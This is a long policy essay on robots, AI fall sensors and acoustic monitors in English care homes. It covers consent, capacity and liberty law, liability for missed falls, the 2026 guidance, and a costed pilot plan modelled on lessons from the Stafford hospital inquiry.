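Residents in Moyle's study also responded to a seal that was switched off. Few people would call a soft toy a fraud, though some families might find it childish. The worry about staffing depends on how owners behave when money is short, and Stafford is strong evidence of that. Older people seem to share this worry. The 2025 review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* cites German research from 2011 in which older people saw robots in a nursing home as a sign of too few staff.

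### Compared with what?

Judging by Francis's findings, today's robots would have done little for Stafford's patients. A delivery robot would probably have left meals out of reach, as staff did, and a lifting robot would have needed a carer when carers were busy elsewhere. The ethical argument assumes a robot that can help when nobody else comes, but no such robot yet exists outside laboratories.

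Suppose a robot could help a patient lying in a soiled bed at three in the morning. She cannot change the hospital's budget, and without the robot nobody would come. It would be cruel to refuse her the machine on principle. The argument that a robot is better than nobody is sound from her point of view.

The argument that a robot is better than nobody is much weaker as a reason for a manager to buy robots, because the manager helps decide whether anybody is there. If a convincing nursing robot had been on sale in 2006, the Trust's board, which was already cutting posts, might well have counted it as a reason to cut more. Patients would then have had a choice between a robot and nobody, but only because the board had removed the nurses. For a manager, the fair comparison is between a robot and the same money spent on staff or something simpler. Hundt similarly asks researchers to compare robots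 with non-robotic alternatives.

Sometimes care homes cannot find staff even when they offer better pay. Care employers in Japan have about twice as many vacancies per applicant as employers in general, and a remote English home may advertise for months without success. The choice there may be between a robot and nobody. That argument is less convincing where the owner has not offered better pay, or has planned for too few carers in the first place. Vacancies in English care homes are currently low, so most owners would find it hard to argue that there is nobody to hire.

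For a rough comparison, suppose a companion robot costs £6,000 and lasts five years, staff spend ten minutes a day cleaning, charging and fetching it, and a carer costs the home £15 an hour.

Carer time that the price would buy: £6,000 ÷ £15 = 400 hours

Spread over five years: 400 hours ÷ 1,825 days ≈ 13 minutes a day

Adding the time spent on the robot: 13 + 10 = 23 minutes a day

The robot is worth buying if residents get more from it than from 23 minutes of a carer's company each day. A seal that several people enjoy every afternoon might be worth it. If staff put it in a cupboard after three months, as people did with many of the robots Wright heard about, its price alone would have paid for more than four hours of care for each day it was used. Sharing may also be difficult. In *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, staff said residents were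 often reluctant to share a robot pet, and many thought each resident should have their own.

The same calculation is harder for a lifting robot, which might prevent back injuries and so keep experienced carers in their jobs. Eggleston and colleagues' results on retention suggest this is possible, but they do not separate the benefit of lifting robots from that of sensors. Neither the Japanese surveys nor Moyle's trial compared robots with spending the same money on carers, so they do not show which would have helped residents more.

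## Who can object to a device, and who answers when it fails?

Staff can put away a robot seal if a resident dislikes it, but a sensor in her bedroom ceiling works whether she likes it or not, and she may not know what it is. Residents who can make the decision for themselves have a right to refuse a device. For those who cannot, the home's staff usually decide, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 has probably reduced the number of residents whose care an outsider must review. If a device fails and a resident comes to harm, the home will normally have to answer for it. It is much less clear who should find out whether the same device is failing in other homes.

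### Refusing a sensor

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions made on behalf of adults in England and Wales who cannot make them themselves. Staff must assume that a resident can decide for herself unless there is evidence she cannot, and they must consider each decision separately. A woman who cannot manage her money may still be able to decide whether she wants a camera over her bed. If she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a choice, she may refuse the camera, even if she has fallen three times that month and everybody thinks refusing is unwise.

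If a resident cannot decide for herself whether to accept a sensor, somebody else must decide in her best interests. This may be someone she chose under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or a court-appointed deputy. Otherwise it is usually the staff responsible for her care. A son or daughter without one of these powers can neither consent for her nor veto the sensor, though many families assume they can. Staff must still consult relatives where practicable. They must also consider what she wants now and what she wanted in the past. If she keeps pulling out the plug, she is expressing a view, even if she cannot explain it. Staff must also consider whether something less restrictive would do, such as a lamp that shows a stick figure instead of one that sends a photograph.

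This arrangement is weak because the home judges its own equipment. A relative who disagrees can go to the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about people who lack capacity, but some residents have no relatives. Councils and NHS bodies must arrange an independent advocate for these residents before serious medical treatment or a long-term move, but not before a home puts sensors in their rooms. A home that installs sensors in every bedroom at once has in effect decided before anyone considers a particular resident.

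CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, a statement updated in May 2026, sets out principles for providers, including that people should have the information to make informed decisions and that providers should offer non-digital care if needed. The regulator also points to the existing rule that staff who ask for consent must know enough about what they are proposing. Under that rule, a carer would need to know who can see the lamp's pictures before asking a resident to accept it.

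Data protection law raises a separate question, which homes easily confuse with the first. Under the UK GDPR, a home needs a lawful basis for collecting information about identifiable people, and health information has extra protection. Consent is often a poor basis in a care home, because a resident who depends on the staff may not feel free to say no. The home can usually rely on another basis, such as its need to provide care. It must still tell residents what information it collects, collect only what it needs, and delete the information when the need ends. If the risk to people's privacy is high, as it almost certainly is with a camera in a bedroom, the home must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which records the risks and how the home will reduce them.

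Many people who work with these rules are unsure how to apply them to AI. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) reported on discussions held in July and August by the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises the sector. He drew on interviews with four technology suppliers and two other organisations, and a meeting of 54 people, mostly from councils. Consent was the most prominent theme. Participants asked what a person must understand to give meaningful consent to AI, and what to do when someone can neither agree nor object. Lacey did not present this as formal research, and people at a meeting about problems will tend to describe problems. But the questions are basic, and some participants were responsible for resolving them in their own councils.

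### When monitoring becomes part of confinement

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from unlawful detention, and detention can include keeping a confused person in a care home. In England, a home that needs to do this must apply to the council under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The council sends assessors from outside the home to consider whether the restrictions are necessary. If the assessors approve the restrictions, the resident gets a representative and can challenge the decision in court.

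From 2014, courts used the "acid test" from the Cheshire West case. A person who could not consent was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, however contented she seemed. Sensors and door alarms could count towards the supervision. Most care home residents with advanced dementia met the test, so councils received more than 300,000 applications a year and could not keep up.

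On 2 June 2026 seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled Cheshire West. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland (AGNI) referred the case, but the ruling also applies in England. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026), the court held that Cheshire West's acid test was wrong, and that a person without capacity to decide where to live can still give valid consent to being there. *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note written for judges that morning, instructed them to look at the whole range of factors in each person's situation. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities which intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

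In cases since then, a person's objections have carried great weight. Judge Hilder described a woman known as BW as objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables", and called her situation the very reason the state must provide safeguards (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026)). In another case, a person's objections to an early evening curfew were "compelling" evidence. The project's volunteers, who observe hearings, complained that judges explained too little about how they reached such decisions (*P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (2026)). That makes it hard for a home to predict which residents still qualify for safeguards.

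It is uncertain how judges will treat electronic monitoring under the new test. A fall detector that doesn't restrict anyone's movement probably adds little to confinement. A door alarm that brings a carer to turn a resident back is plainly part of confinement, and a bed sensor may be too if staff respond to each alert by putting the resident back to bed. Monitoring can also give residents more freedom, since a home might leave the garden door unlocked if a sensor will show staff who has gone out.

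The greater effect on monitoring is likely to be indirect. A resident who shouts that she wants to go home may still get an assessor, but one who has stopped asking or never liked to make a fuss is less likely to. Francis found that Stafford's patients were often reluctant to insist on care. Assessors were outsiders with a reason to ask why a resident had a camera in her room, although inspecting equipment was not their job and many applications waited so long that nobody came.

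Some protection remains for people who no longer count as deprived of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Burrows considered what the right to private and family life requires for them. That right covers surveillance, which must be justified and proportionate. A resident can enforce the right directly against a private care home if the council arranged or helps pay for her place. A resident who pays all her own fees generally cannot, so she must rely on capacity law, data protection law and the CQC.

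### What residents, relatives and staff think

Few researchers have asked residents with dementia what they think of sensors. In a study published in 2015, Alistair Niemeijer and his colleagues observed people in two Dutch residential facilities, one for people with dementia and one for people with learning disabilities. Some residents used the extra freedom to walk around. Others resisted the devices because they felt stigmatised, missed company or did not like being watched. A study of two facilities cannot show how common each reaction is, but it shows that people who might fail a capacity test can still object to surveillance.

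Relatives often have stronger reasons to want cameras, since they cannot be there at night and know that staff may not tell them everything. It took secret filming to expose the abuse at Winterbourne View. Lacey found that practitioners wanted clearer guidance on cameras that families install themselves. Such a camera may show whether anyone answered the call bell, but it also films a woman being washed, and the relative watching may be the one she would least want to see it. In *Cameras on Beds* (2019), Clara Berridge, Jodi Halpern and Karen Levy surveyed staff at American care facilities about cameras in residents' rooms. Staff raised concerns about residents' privacy and dignity, and about the effect on morale and recruitment.

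Staff have doubts about robots as well as cameras. Nursing staff in the studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed worried about ethics and safety, and an earlier review that the team cites found concerns about privacy. Most of the studies drew on interviews with fewer than ten staff, so they are better evidence of what the worries are than of how common they are.

Nobody seems to have measured whether monitoring makes care staff less willing to report their own mistakes. There is good reason to fear that it does, since colleagues who saw what happened to Helene Donnelly at Stafford kept quiet. A carer who expects a manager to use the log against her might press the lamp's pause button too often, or mark an alert as answered without leaving the corridor.

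A log can also protect staff, for example by showing that two carers received five alerts within ten minutes and could not have answered them all. Whether carers welcome the log will depend largely on how colleagues were treated when it reflected badly on them.

### One missed fall

Suppose a woman with dementia gets out of bed at 1:40 one morning, falls and breaks her hip. The AI sensor on her ceiling sends no alert. Staff used to look in on her every two hours, but since the home bought the sensors, staff now check only at midnight and at six. A carer finds her at six, more than four hours later. The software may have misread the image because a blanket covered her. The Wi-Fi may have dropped out, or somebody may have paused the sensor and forgotten to restart it.

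The home has the most to do. It must get her medical help and notify the CQC of a serious injury. The duty of candour will normally apply, because a broken hip needs treatment to prevent lasting harm. To satisfy it, the home would have to tell the family that the sensor was silent and that staff had stopped checking every two hours, not only that she "had a fall in the night". If there is reason to suspect neglect, the home should also tell the council.

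If the family sues, the home will find it hard to blame the software. In summer 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under a senior judge, published a statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Some organisations owe duties that they cannot hand over to a contractor. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, note that such duties are rare but may arise in care homes. In the statement's example, an NHS trust with a faulty diagnostic tool would be liable to the patient and could then claim a contribution from the developer. The trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The statement does not bind judges, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out,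 and no court has yet applied it to a missed fall.

The family would still face a difficulty peculiar to alarms, because she would have broken her hip even if the sensor had worked. The failure left her on the floor for four hours, so the family would have to show what harm the delay did, such as pressure damage or dehydration. They could also argue that the home should have kept up its checks. That claim would concern the managers' own decision, and might be easier to prove than a fault in the software.

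The supplier's duties depend on ordinary negligence law and on its contract with the home, which may limit what the home can recover. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thought a developer was more likely to be liable the more its system could do without human input. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but it was written for physical goods. It probably covers a lamp with software inside it, but may not cover a program that analyses care records over the internet.

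The Law Commission's consultation *Product liability*, open until 14 January 2027, proposes treating software and AI as products. It also proposes presuming that a product was defective where proving it is exceptionally difficult, which would help a family with no access to the supplier's data. The Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, and they would take effect only if Parliament acted on them.

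The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Whether a fall sensor is one depends largely on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. The NHS's *Social care guide* warns buyers that the way they use a product can also make it a medical device. If the sensor is a medical device, the manufacturer must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and the home can report them through the agency's Yellow Card scheme. If it is an ordinary alarm, neither reporting route applies. Even a regulated product may have had little scrutiny. The government's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be in Class I, the lowest-risk category, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared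 responsibility*).

The CQC does not approve individual technologies. It can ask whether the home managed the risk, and under Regulation 12 it can prosecute if unsafe care caused avoidable harm. VODG's *AI in Adult Social Care*, advice from a group that represents disability charities, describes the regulator as holding providers accountable whether or not an AI tool was involved. Yet the CQC itself lists unclear accountability and liability when things go wrong as a risk of AI.

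The council must make enquiries if it has reason to suspect neglect of someone who needs care and cannot protect herself, whoever pays her fees. If it pays, it can also use its contract to demand the logs and ask why the home reduced its checks, but it has no general duty to test the sensor. In Lancashire and South Cumbria, the integrated care board chose and paid for the lamps, so a home there might reasonably have assumed someone had already examined them.

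A home must tell its insurer about anything that would affect a prudent insurer's judgement of the risk, and replacing night checks with software probably qualifies. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, though managers may fear that apologising will invalidate their cover or concede the case. An insurer that covers hundreds of homes may be among the first to see several claims about the same sensor, but it has no general duty to warn the other homes.

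The family can probably find somebody to sue, though talk of an "accountability gap" in AI sometimes suggests otherwise. The gap is in connecting failures across homes. If a sensor misses one fall in each of twenty homes, each manager may know only of their own case and put it down to bad luck or Wi-Fi. The supplier is best placed to see the pattern but has the most to lose by announcing it. Unless the sensor is a medical device, no public body clearly has the job of putting the twenty reports together.

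### The guidance of September and November 2026

The government published two sets of guidance in the autumn, and neither closes this gap. The Department of Health and Social Care issued the first, for care providers, on 29 September. It introduces the available tools and advises on good practice. If a home uses AI to write care plans, a member of staff must review each plan for accuracy, and the department concedes there is little evidence that AI can write truly personalised ones.

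Unlike the section on care planning, the section on sensors does not list issues to be aware of, and it describes AI systems as having "the capability to think independently", much like a human. This could mislead a manager who is deciding how many carers to put on at night. Carers can correct a bad care plan, but human review is a limited safeguard for sensors because carers cannot review an alert that never came.

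The second is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education and the health department published jointly on 20 November. It covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight in children's and adults' social care in England. It is primarily for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. It is non-statutory, so it lacks the weight of statutory guidance, which councils must normally follow unless they have a good reason not to.

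The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), mostly gives examples of office work, such as an AI tool in Swindon that cut social workers' administrative time by 63%. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI. When a council uses software to summarise case notes, the responsible organisation is fairly obvious. Care homes are secondary in a document written for councils, and neither set of guidance is written for the companies that make sensors or for the residents whom the sensors monitor.

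Professional regulators are also preparing shared principles on AI, according to the *Joint Statement of Intent* from the PSA, which oversees them. These principles should help nurses, but most care home staff are care workers, who have no professional regulator.

Care leaders were still unsure what the rules required in the week after the September guidance. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 of them for Care England and its partners. Most used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. They consistently named unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle, and many had written their own policies. The sample is very small and probably weighted towards enthusiasts, and the respondents must have answered before they could have absorbed the new guidance. But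 managers with the least interest in AI are unlikely to understand the rules better.

The people Lacey heard from supported having a "human in the loop", but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service. They also feared that services under pressure to save money would introduce AI before anyone had thought through the legal and ethical questions. The Trust's board made a similar mistake with its job cuts in 2006.

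### Everybody's job

Francis found that organisations at Stafford assumed some other body was keeping watch. The same assumption would be easy to make about sensors in care homes, which he did not discuss. A home could buy a sensor because an NHS body recommended it, and the NHS body could assume that the MHRA had checked it. The MHRA may be unaware of it, and a CQC inspector may be satisfied with a risk assessment on file.

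In September, the National Commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model" that would give manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts would state which risks each side must control, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden. HSSIB, the NHS safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that AI safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation".

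That is true, but shared responsibility was part of the problem at Stafford. The Commission's model is better than Stafford's arrangements to the extent that the duties are distinct and somebody checks that each party has done its part. The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in use and a public, searchable record of safety incidents (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). Such a record could reveal the twenty missed falls. But the Commission was concerned with health care, the government has yet to respond, and the recommendations would not cover a fall sensor that is not a medical device.

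### Finding out why it failed

An investigator needs to know what the machine did. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the machine's sensors picked up and how the software responded. In a later paper with Macrae and others, they imagined a robot that fails to call for help when the grandmother it looks after stops moving. They argued that the recorder would be only a start, since investigators would also have to interview people and examine how the robot came to be there.

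Macrae's analysis of a fatal accident shows why an inquiry should look beyond the device that failed. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The operator, whose job was to take over, was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Macrae grouped the sources of risk in the accident under five headings, only one of which was technology. An inquiry into the software alone would have missed the decision to remove the second operator, just as an inquiry into the sensor alone would miss the decision to stop checking on the resident at two and four.

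Many fall sensors save images only when they detect a fall, so they leave no record of the falls they miss. To explain a missed fall, a sensor would have to keep everything for a day or two and let staff preserve the recording after an accident. That means recording continuously in a bedroom, which residents may reasonably refuse and which is hard to reconcile with collecting as little data as possible. A less intrusive record would leave out the images and keep the software version, the connection status, any use of the pause button, and the time and recipient of each alert. It would show a Wi-Fi failure or a forgotten pause, but not why the software mistook a woman under a blanket for an empty floor.

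Someone independent would also have to read the record. HSSIB is the nearest equivalent to the air accident investigators, and the law protects what witnesses tell it, which might reassure a carer who had left a sensor on pause. But its remit is health care, and its current AI investigation is about software that writes up conversations in hospitals. In 2025 Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB into the CQC, which would make it harder for HSSIB to investigate the CQC's own part in a failure.

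If the woman dies, there may be an inquest. A coroner who thinks action could prevent further deaths must report this to anyone with the power to act, including a supplier, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. If she survives, the home, the council and the supplier will probably each be left to decide what to investigate, with the supplier holding most of the evidence.

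## How would a care home introduce technology if it heeded the inquiry?

Francis warned in his 2013 report that reorganising a service can look like action while leaving its hardest problems alone. He also found that the Trust had made major changes without assessing the risk to patients. He wanted boards to seek and record the advice of their clinical and nursing leaders before any major change to staffing or facilities. Before ministers reorganised the NHS again, he wanted them to publish answers to basic questions, such as what the problem was and whether the existing structure could solve it. A care home could plan the introduction of sensors in the same way.

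### The idea from Boston

The Trust merged its wards into large floors in much the way a care home might buy a device after seeing it work somewhere else. Francis traced the idea to a visit that senior managers made in 1998 to a hospital in Boston, Massachusetts. They had no other evidence for it, and the American hospital worked in very different conditions. On 3 January 2006 the Trust's management board received a plan for a surgical floor that was meant to save £594,000 a year by employing about 22 fewer nursing staff. The managers wanted a risk assessment, but the Trust's directors approved the plan nine days later, and their minutes do not mention one.

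Staff from one ward told the directors they were worried about infection, mixed-sex wards and the mix of specialties. The chief executive said their views would be "noted". Somebody suggested that the management board discuss the floors at every meeting, but the project was not on its agenda in March, April or May. Once the wards had merged, three trained nurses might cover two of them out of hours, with one going back and forth. Toni Brisby, who chaired the Trust when it approved the scheme, later called it "a really bad idea".

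### Four carers or three

Suppose a care home has 40 residents on two floors and four carers at night, who check on everybody every two hours. The owner wants to install acoustic monitors in the bedrooms, stop the routine checks and cut the night staff to three. The monitors are a realistic choice. The Department of Health and Social Care recommends them as a way to reduce night checks, and the Muscliff home in Bournemouth already uses them for this. In the department's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43% of care providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, a broad category that probably includes simple alarms.

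Residents per carer: 40 ÷ 4 = 10, rising to 40 ÷ 3 ≈ 13.3

Two-person tasks possible at once: two with four carers, one with three

The second line matters more because many frail residents need two carers to turn them in bed or take them to the toilet. If three carers are on shift and there are 12 such tasks a night, at 15 minutes each, one carer will be alone with the other residents for a total of three hours. If a monitor detects a fall during that time, the lone carer can reach the resident but may have to wait for a colleague before lifting her. With four carers, two would be free to go.

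The owner may argue that the monitors will save enough work to make up for the missing carer. Suppose a ten-hour night shift has five rounds of checks, and each check takes two minutes.

Work saved by stopping the checks: 40 residents × 5 rounds × 2 minutes = 400 minutes

Work lost with one carer: 10 hours × 60 = 600 minutes

Three carers would be 200 minutes short each night before answering any alerts, and eight false alerts at three minutes each would add another 24 minutes. Night carers may have some time to spare, and residents who sleep better may need less help, but the owner should have to show this. Employing one fewer carer would save £54,750 a year at £15 an hour, which gives the owner a strong incentive to assume it without checking.

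### What to write down first

The plan to merge the Trust's wards presented better care and lower costs as one scheme, and Jan Harry, the director of nursing, told Francis that the savings were "fortuitous". The home's owner should therefore write two proposals, one for installing monitors to reduce falls and broken sleep, and one for losing a carer to reduce the wage bill. The home might find the first worthwhile and the second unsafe. It might also find a cheaper solution. If the problem is that checks wake people, staff could start by checking sound sleepers less often. The manager would need about a day with the rotas and the falls records to work this out.

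The home would then assess in writing how each proposal would affect residents' care. When the Trust cut jobs in 2006, managers summarised the risks, but they did not include the loss of nurses on the medical wards, and they stated that many of the changes in surgery would have a low impact. Francis could not find anybody who accepted responsibility for advising on how the cuts would affect nursing. The home's assessment should name its author and consider each resident individually. It should list what carers do for them on their rounds, such as offering a drink, changing a pad or turning somebody who cannot move, because a monitor does none of this. The author also has to work out what staff will do when the Wi-Fi fails, and how three people would move 40 residents in a fire.

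The night carers will know many of the answers. A nurse from outside the home should read the draft, and the owner should record her advice and any reasons for rejecting it. This might take two days of the manager's time and half a day of the nurse's.

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* covers part of the work. It checks software in five areas: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, the exchange of data with other systems, and ease of use. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* explains that the manufacturer completes the form and the care provider uses it in its own checks. NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* advises doing this even for a product offered on trial. The form should help a home ask good questions about a monitor, but it covers only the product, so a monitor could meet the criteria however few carers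 the home had at night.

Many homes would struggle to use the form properly. NHS England's *Other regulatory and assurance processes* acknowledges that some social care organisations are not equipped for the specialist work it requires. Councils and integrated care boards should still use the form when they buy technology for social care, but the government has not settled what should happen when a home buys its own. *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026), a government blog post from May, describes work on standards that might eventually help.

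Two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, come closer to what the Trust lacked. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what will reduce the risk, and a qualified clinician to oversee the work. A home with no nurses would have to find that clinician elsewhere. NHS England is still reviewing both standards. Even a home that cannot follow DCB0160 in full could keep a hazard log, which needs only a spreadsheet and honest entries.

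The government's September guidance also refers providers to the Oxford Project, which brought together more than 70 people and organisations, including care workers and people who receive care. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025), the participants based their guidance on the fundamental values of care. Their guidance should help a home decide whom to consult and what it wants technology to do for residents. But the project was about generative AI, software that writes text, and most of the danger from a bedroom monitor is that it will miss something.

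### A pilot that could show the monitors failing

In Social Care Today's *Reducing falls in care homes with Earzz acoustic monitoring* (2024), a supplier reports that falls dropped from 13 to two over five weeks in a Norfolk home, and from four to none in another care group. The drop from four to none could be chance, because if falls were equally likely before and after, all four would happen in the earlier period one time in 16. The drop from 13 to two is very unlikely to be chance, but there was no comparison group, so something other than the monitors may have caused it.

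For 12 weeks, the 40-resident home could use monitors on the ground floor only, with four carers and the usual checks on both floors. Any other change, such as an outbreak of flu, would probably affect both floors. The residents who fall most could have monitors immediately, whichever floor they live on, and the manager would leave them out of the comparison.

Falls would still be a poor measure for such a small pilot. If the home has 30 falls a year at night, each floor would average about three and a half in 12 weeks. By chance, a floor would have one or none about 14% of the time, which a keen supplier could present as a reduction of 70% or more. Response times would be more useful because every alert and call bell produces one, so the manager would soon have hundreds. The manager should look at the longest waits as well as the average, and time the bells on both floors, because carers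 who hurry downstairs to answer alerts may neglect the people upstairs. This would make the monitors look better than they are.

The manager also needs to count harm, including injuries, new pressure sores and residents found wet in the morning.

The usual checks have to continue during this period so that staff can find out what the monitors miss. *In-Home Evaluation of the Neo Care Artificial Intelligence Sound-Based Fall Detection System* describes a similar method. For 12 weeks, people in 18 households, all aged 65 or over and at risk of falling, kept a record of events, and researchers compared it with the system's log. Carers could do the same by noting whenever they found somebody on the floor or in distress. If they recorded ten such events and the monitors had sent alerts for seven, the monitors' sensitivity, the share of real events they detected, would be 70%. The true figure could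 be lower, since carers miss events too.

If the results were good, the home could put monitors upstairs as well. For another 12 weeks, staff on the ground floor would stop routine checks on the residents whose assessments supported it, while the checks upstairs continued and the number of carers stayed at four. The owner would have enough information to consider three carers only after this stage, and that would need its own trial. The home would test fewer checks and fewer carers separately because the Trust merged its wards, cut posts and replaced nurses with healthcare assistants at much the same time, which made it hard to tell how much harm each change had done.

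### Watching and asking

During the pilot, somebody who does not normally work nights should make unannounced night visits, perhaps six of three hours each, to see whether carers who answer an alert ask the resident what she needs or simply turn it off. Leamy and colleagues had to watch nurses' hourly rounds to learn how little the signed forms showed about them. Francis thought the Trust's directors may have separated strategy, which was their job, too rigidly from the daily running of the hospital, which they left to managers. A care home owner who read the monitoring company's reports but never visited at night could make the same mistake.

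The Trust's directors were shocked when they eventually met members of Cure the NHS. Francis thought they would have been less shocked if anybody had told them what was in the complaints. During the pilot, the manager, rather than the night carers, should ask residents and relatives specific questions, such as whether anybody came when the resident called out and whether she was thirsty in the morning. Relatives usually visit during the day, so they may know little about the nights. Some residents with dementia will not be able to answer, but staff can record how rested and settled they are in the morning. Asking the questions would take about 13 hours, at 20 minutes for each resident.

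Staff, including the agency workers who fill in for them, need training before the monitors go live. Training also needs to continue after the first group, as the Trust's experience with heart monitors showed. At the usual rate of turnover, a home that trains 12 night carers should expect to train three more within a year. Training should include practice, such as setting off an alert at 3 am and timing the response. In May 2024, a group of care workers from England, Scotland and Wales met in Oxford and wrote The Careworkers’ Charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024). Like the Oxford Project, they concentrated on generative AI, but the manager could use their statement to start a conversation with the night staff.

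### When to stop, and what to tell the board

The Trust's directors often thought it was enough to start something, such as a new governance structure or a new chief executive's tenure, and left the executives to get on with it. A home could avoid this by deciding before the pilot what would end it. It might restart the checks if a resident lay on the floor for more than 30 minutes without an alert, or if more than one alert in ten went unanswered for ten minutes. The senior carer on duty should be able to restart them that night without asking the owner, who has a financial reason to wait. The home should also keep the fourth carer's job open until the trial with three carers has ended, because lost posts can take years to restore, as they did at Stafford.

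The results should go to the board in enough detail for it to disagree with the manager. Good results can hide poor ones. The Care Home Environment's report on the north London homes gives "up to" figures and results from individual homes, such as a fall in ambulance call-outs from 33 to none in one of them. These figures don't show what happened in the least successful home. A useful report to the board would give the results for both floors, the longest wait and its cause, every event the monitors missed, and any objections from carers in their own words.

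Reporting to the board may not help much in a small company, where the board may be the owner and a relative. The owner could send the same report to residents' families and to the council that pays for some of the places. Some owners would refuse, but a council could make the report a condition of its contract.

### Is this too much for a small home?

Providers and suppliers can reasonably object that all this keeps useful tools from residents. Care England's webinar page *Redefining Overnight Care* makes the case for acoustic monitoring, arguing that routine rounds break up residents' sleep and leave a "Safety Vacuum" between checks. Both points are fair. The trade association techUK makes the broader case for technology in *Why digital adult social care transformation is central* (2026). The government also accepts that checks can become a burden. It cut the number of questions in the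 DTAC by a quarter in February 2026, and techUK's *Event roundup* (2026) reports that officials wanted a lighter process that kept the protections for patients. The clinical safety officer named in the form no longer needs NHS Digital's training, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026).

The delay could harm residents. If the monitors reduced falls by 32%, as the lamps in Lancashire and South Cumbria seem to have done, the upper floor would have about one more fall during its 12-week wait than it would with monitors, and that fall could break someone's hip. But a home that stopped its checks on the first night could do much more harm if the monitors turned out to miss many falls.

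For the whole plan, a rough estimate is:

Staff time: 8 hours on the problem + 20 on the assessment + 24 on training + 18 on observation + 13 on residents and families + 24 on weekly reviews = 107 hours

Cost of that time at £20 an hour: 107 × £20 = £2,140

Wages for the fourth carer during the 24 weeks: 168 nights × £150 = £25,200

The total cost is about half of what the owner hopes to save in the first year. More than 90% of it pays for keeping a carer for six more months, so the "delay" is mostly in cutting staff. The ground floor gets its monitors straight away.

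The 107 hours are harder to find for a manager who also covers shifts. The full process makes sense only when monitors will replace checks or carers. A home that adds monitors and keeps both could do much less, because a missed alert would leave residents no worse off than before. It would need consent or a best-interests decision for each resident, a data protection assessment, training, and a few weeks of comparing the carers' notes with the log.

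It would also be wasteful for each home to do all of this work alone. An integrated care board or a council could test how many falls a monitor misses, as Lancashire and South Cumbria could with 800 lamps, and publish the results for every home. But it could not tell a manager which of her residents lie awake silently, or how long it takes to walk the length of her building at night.
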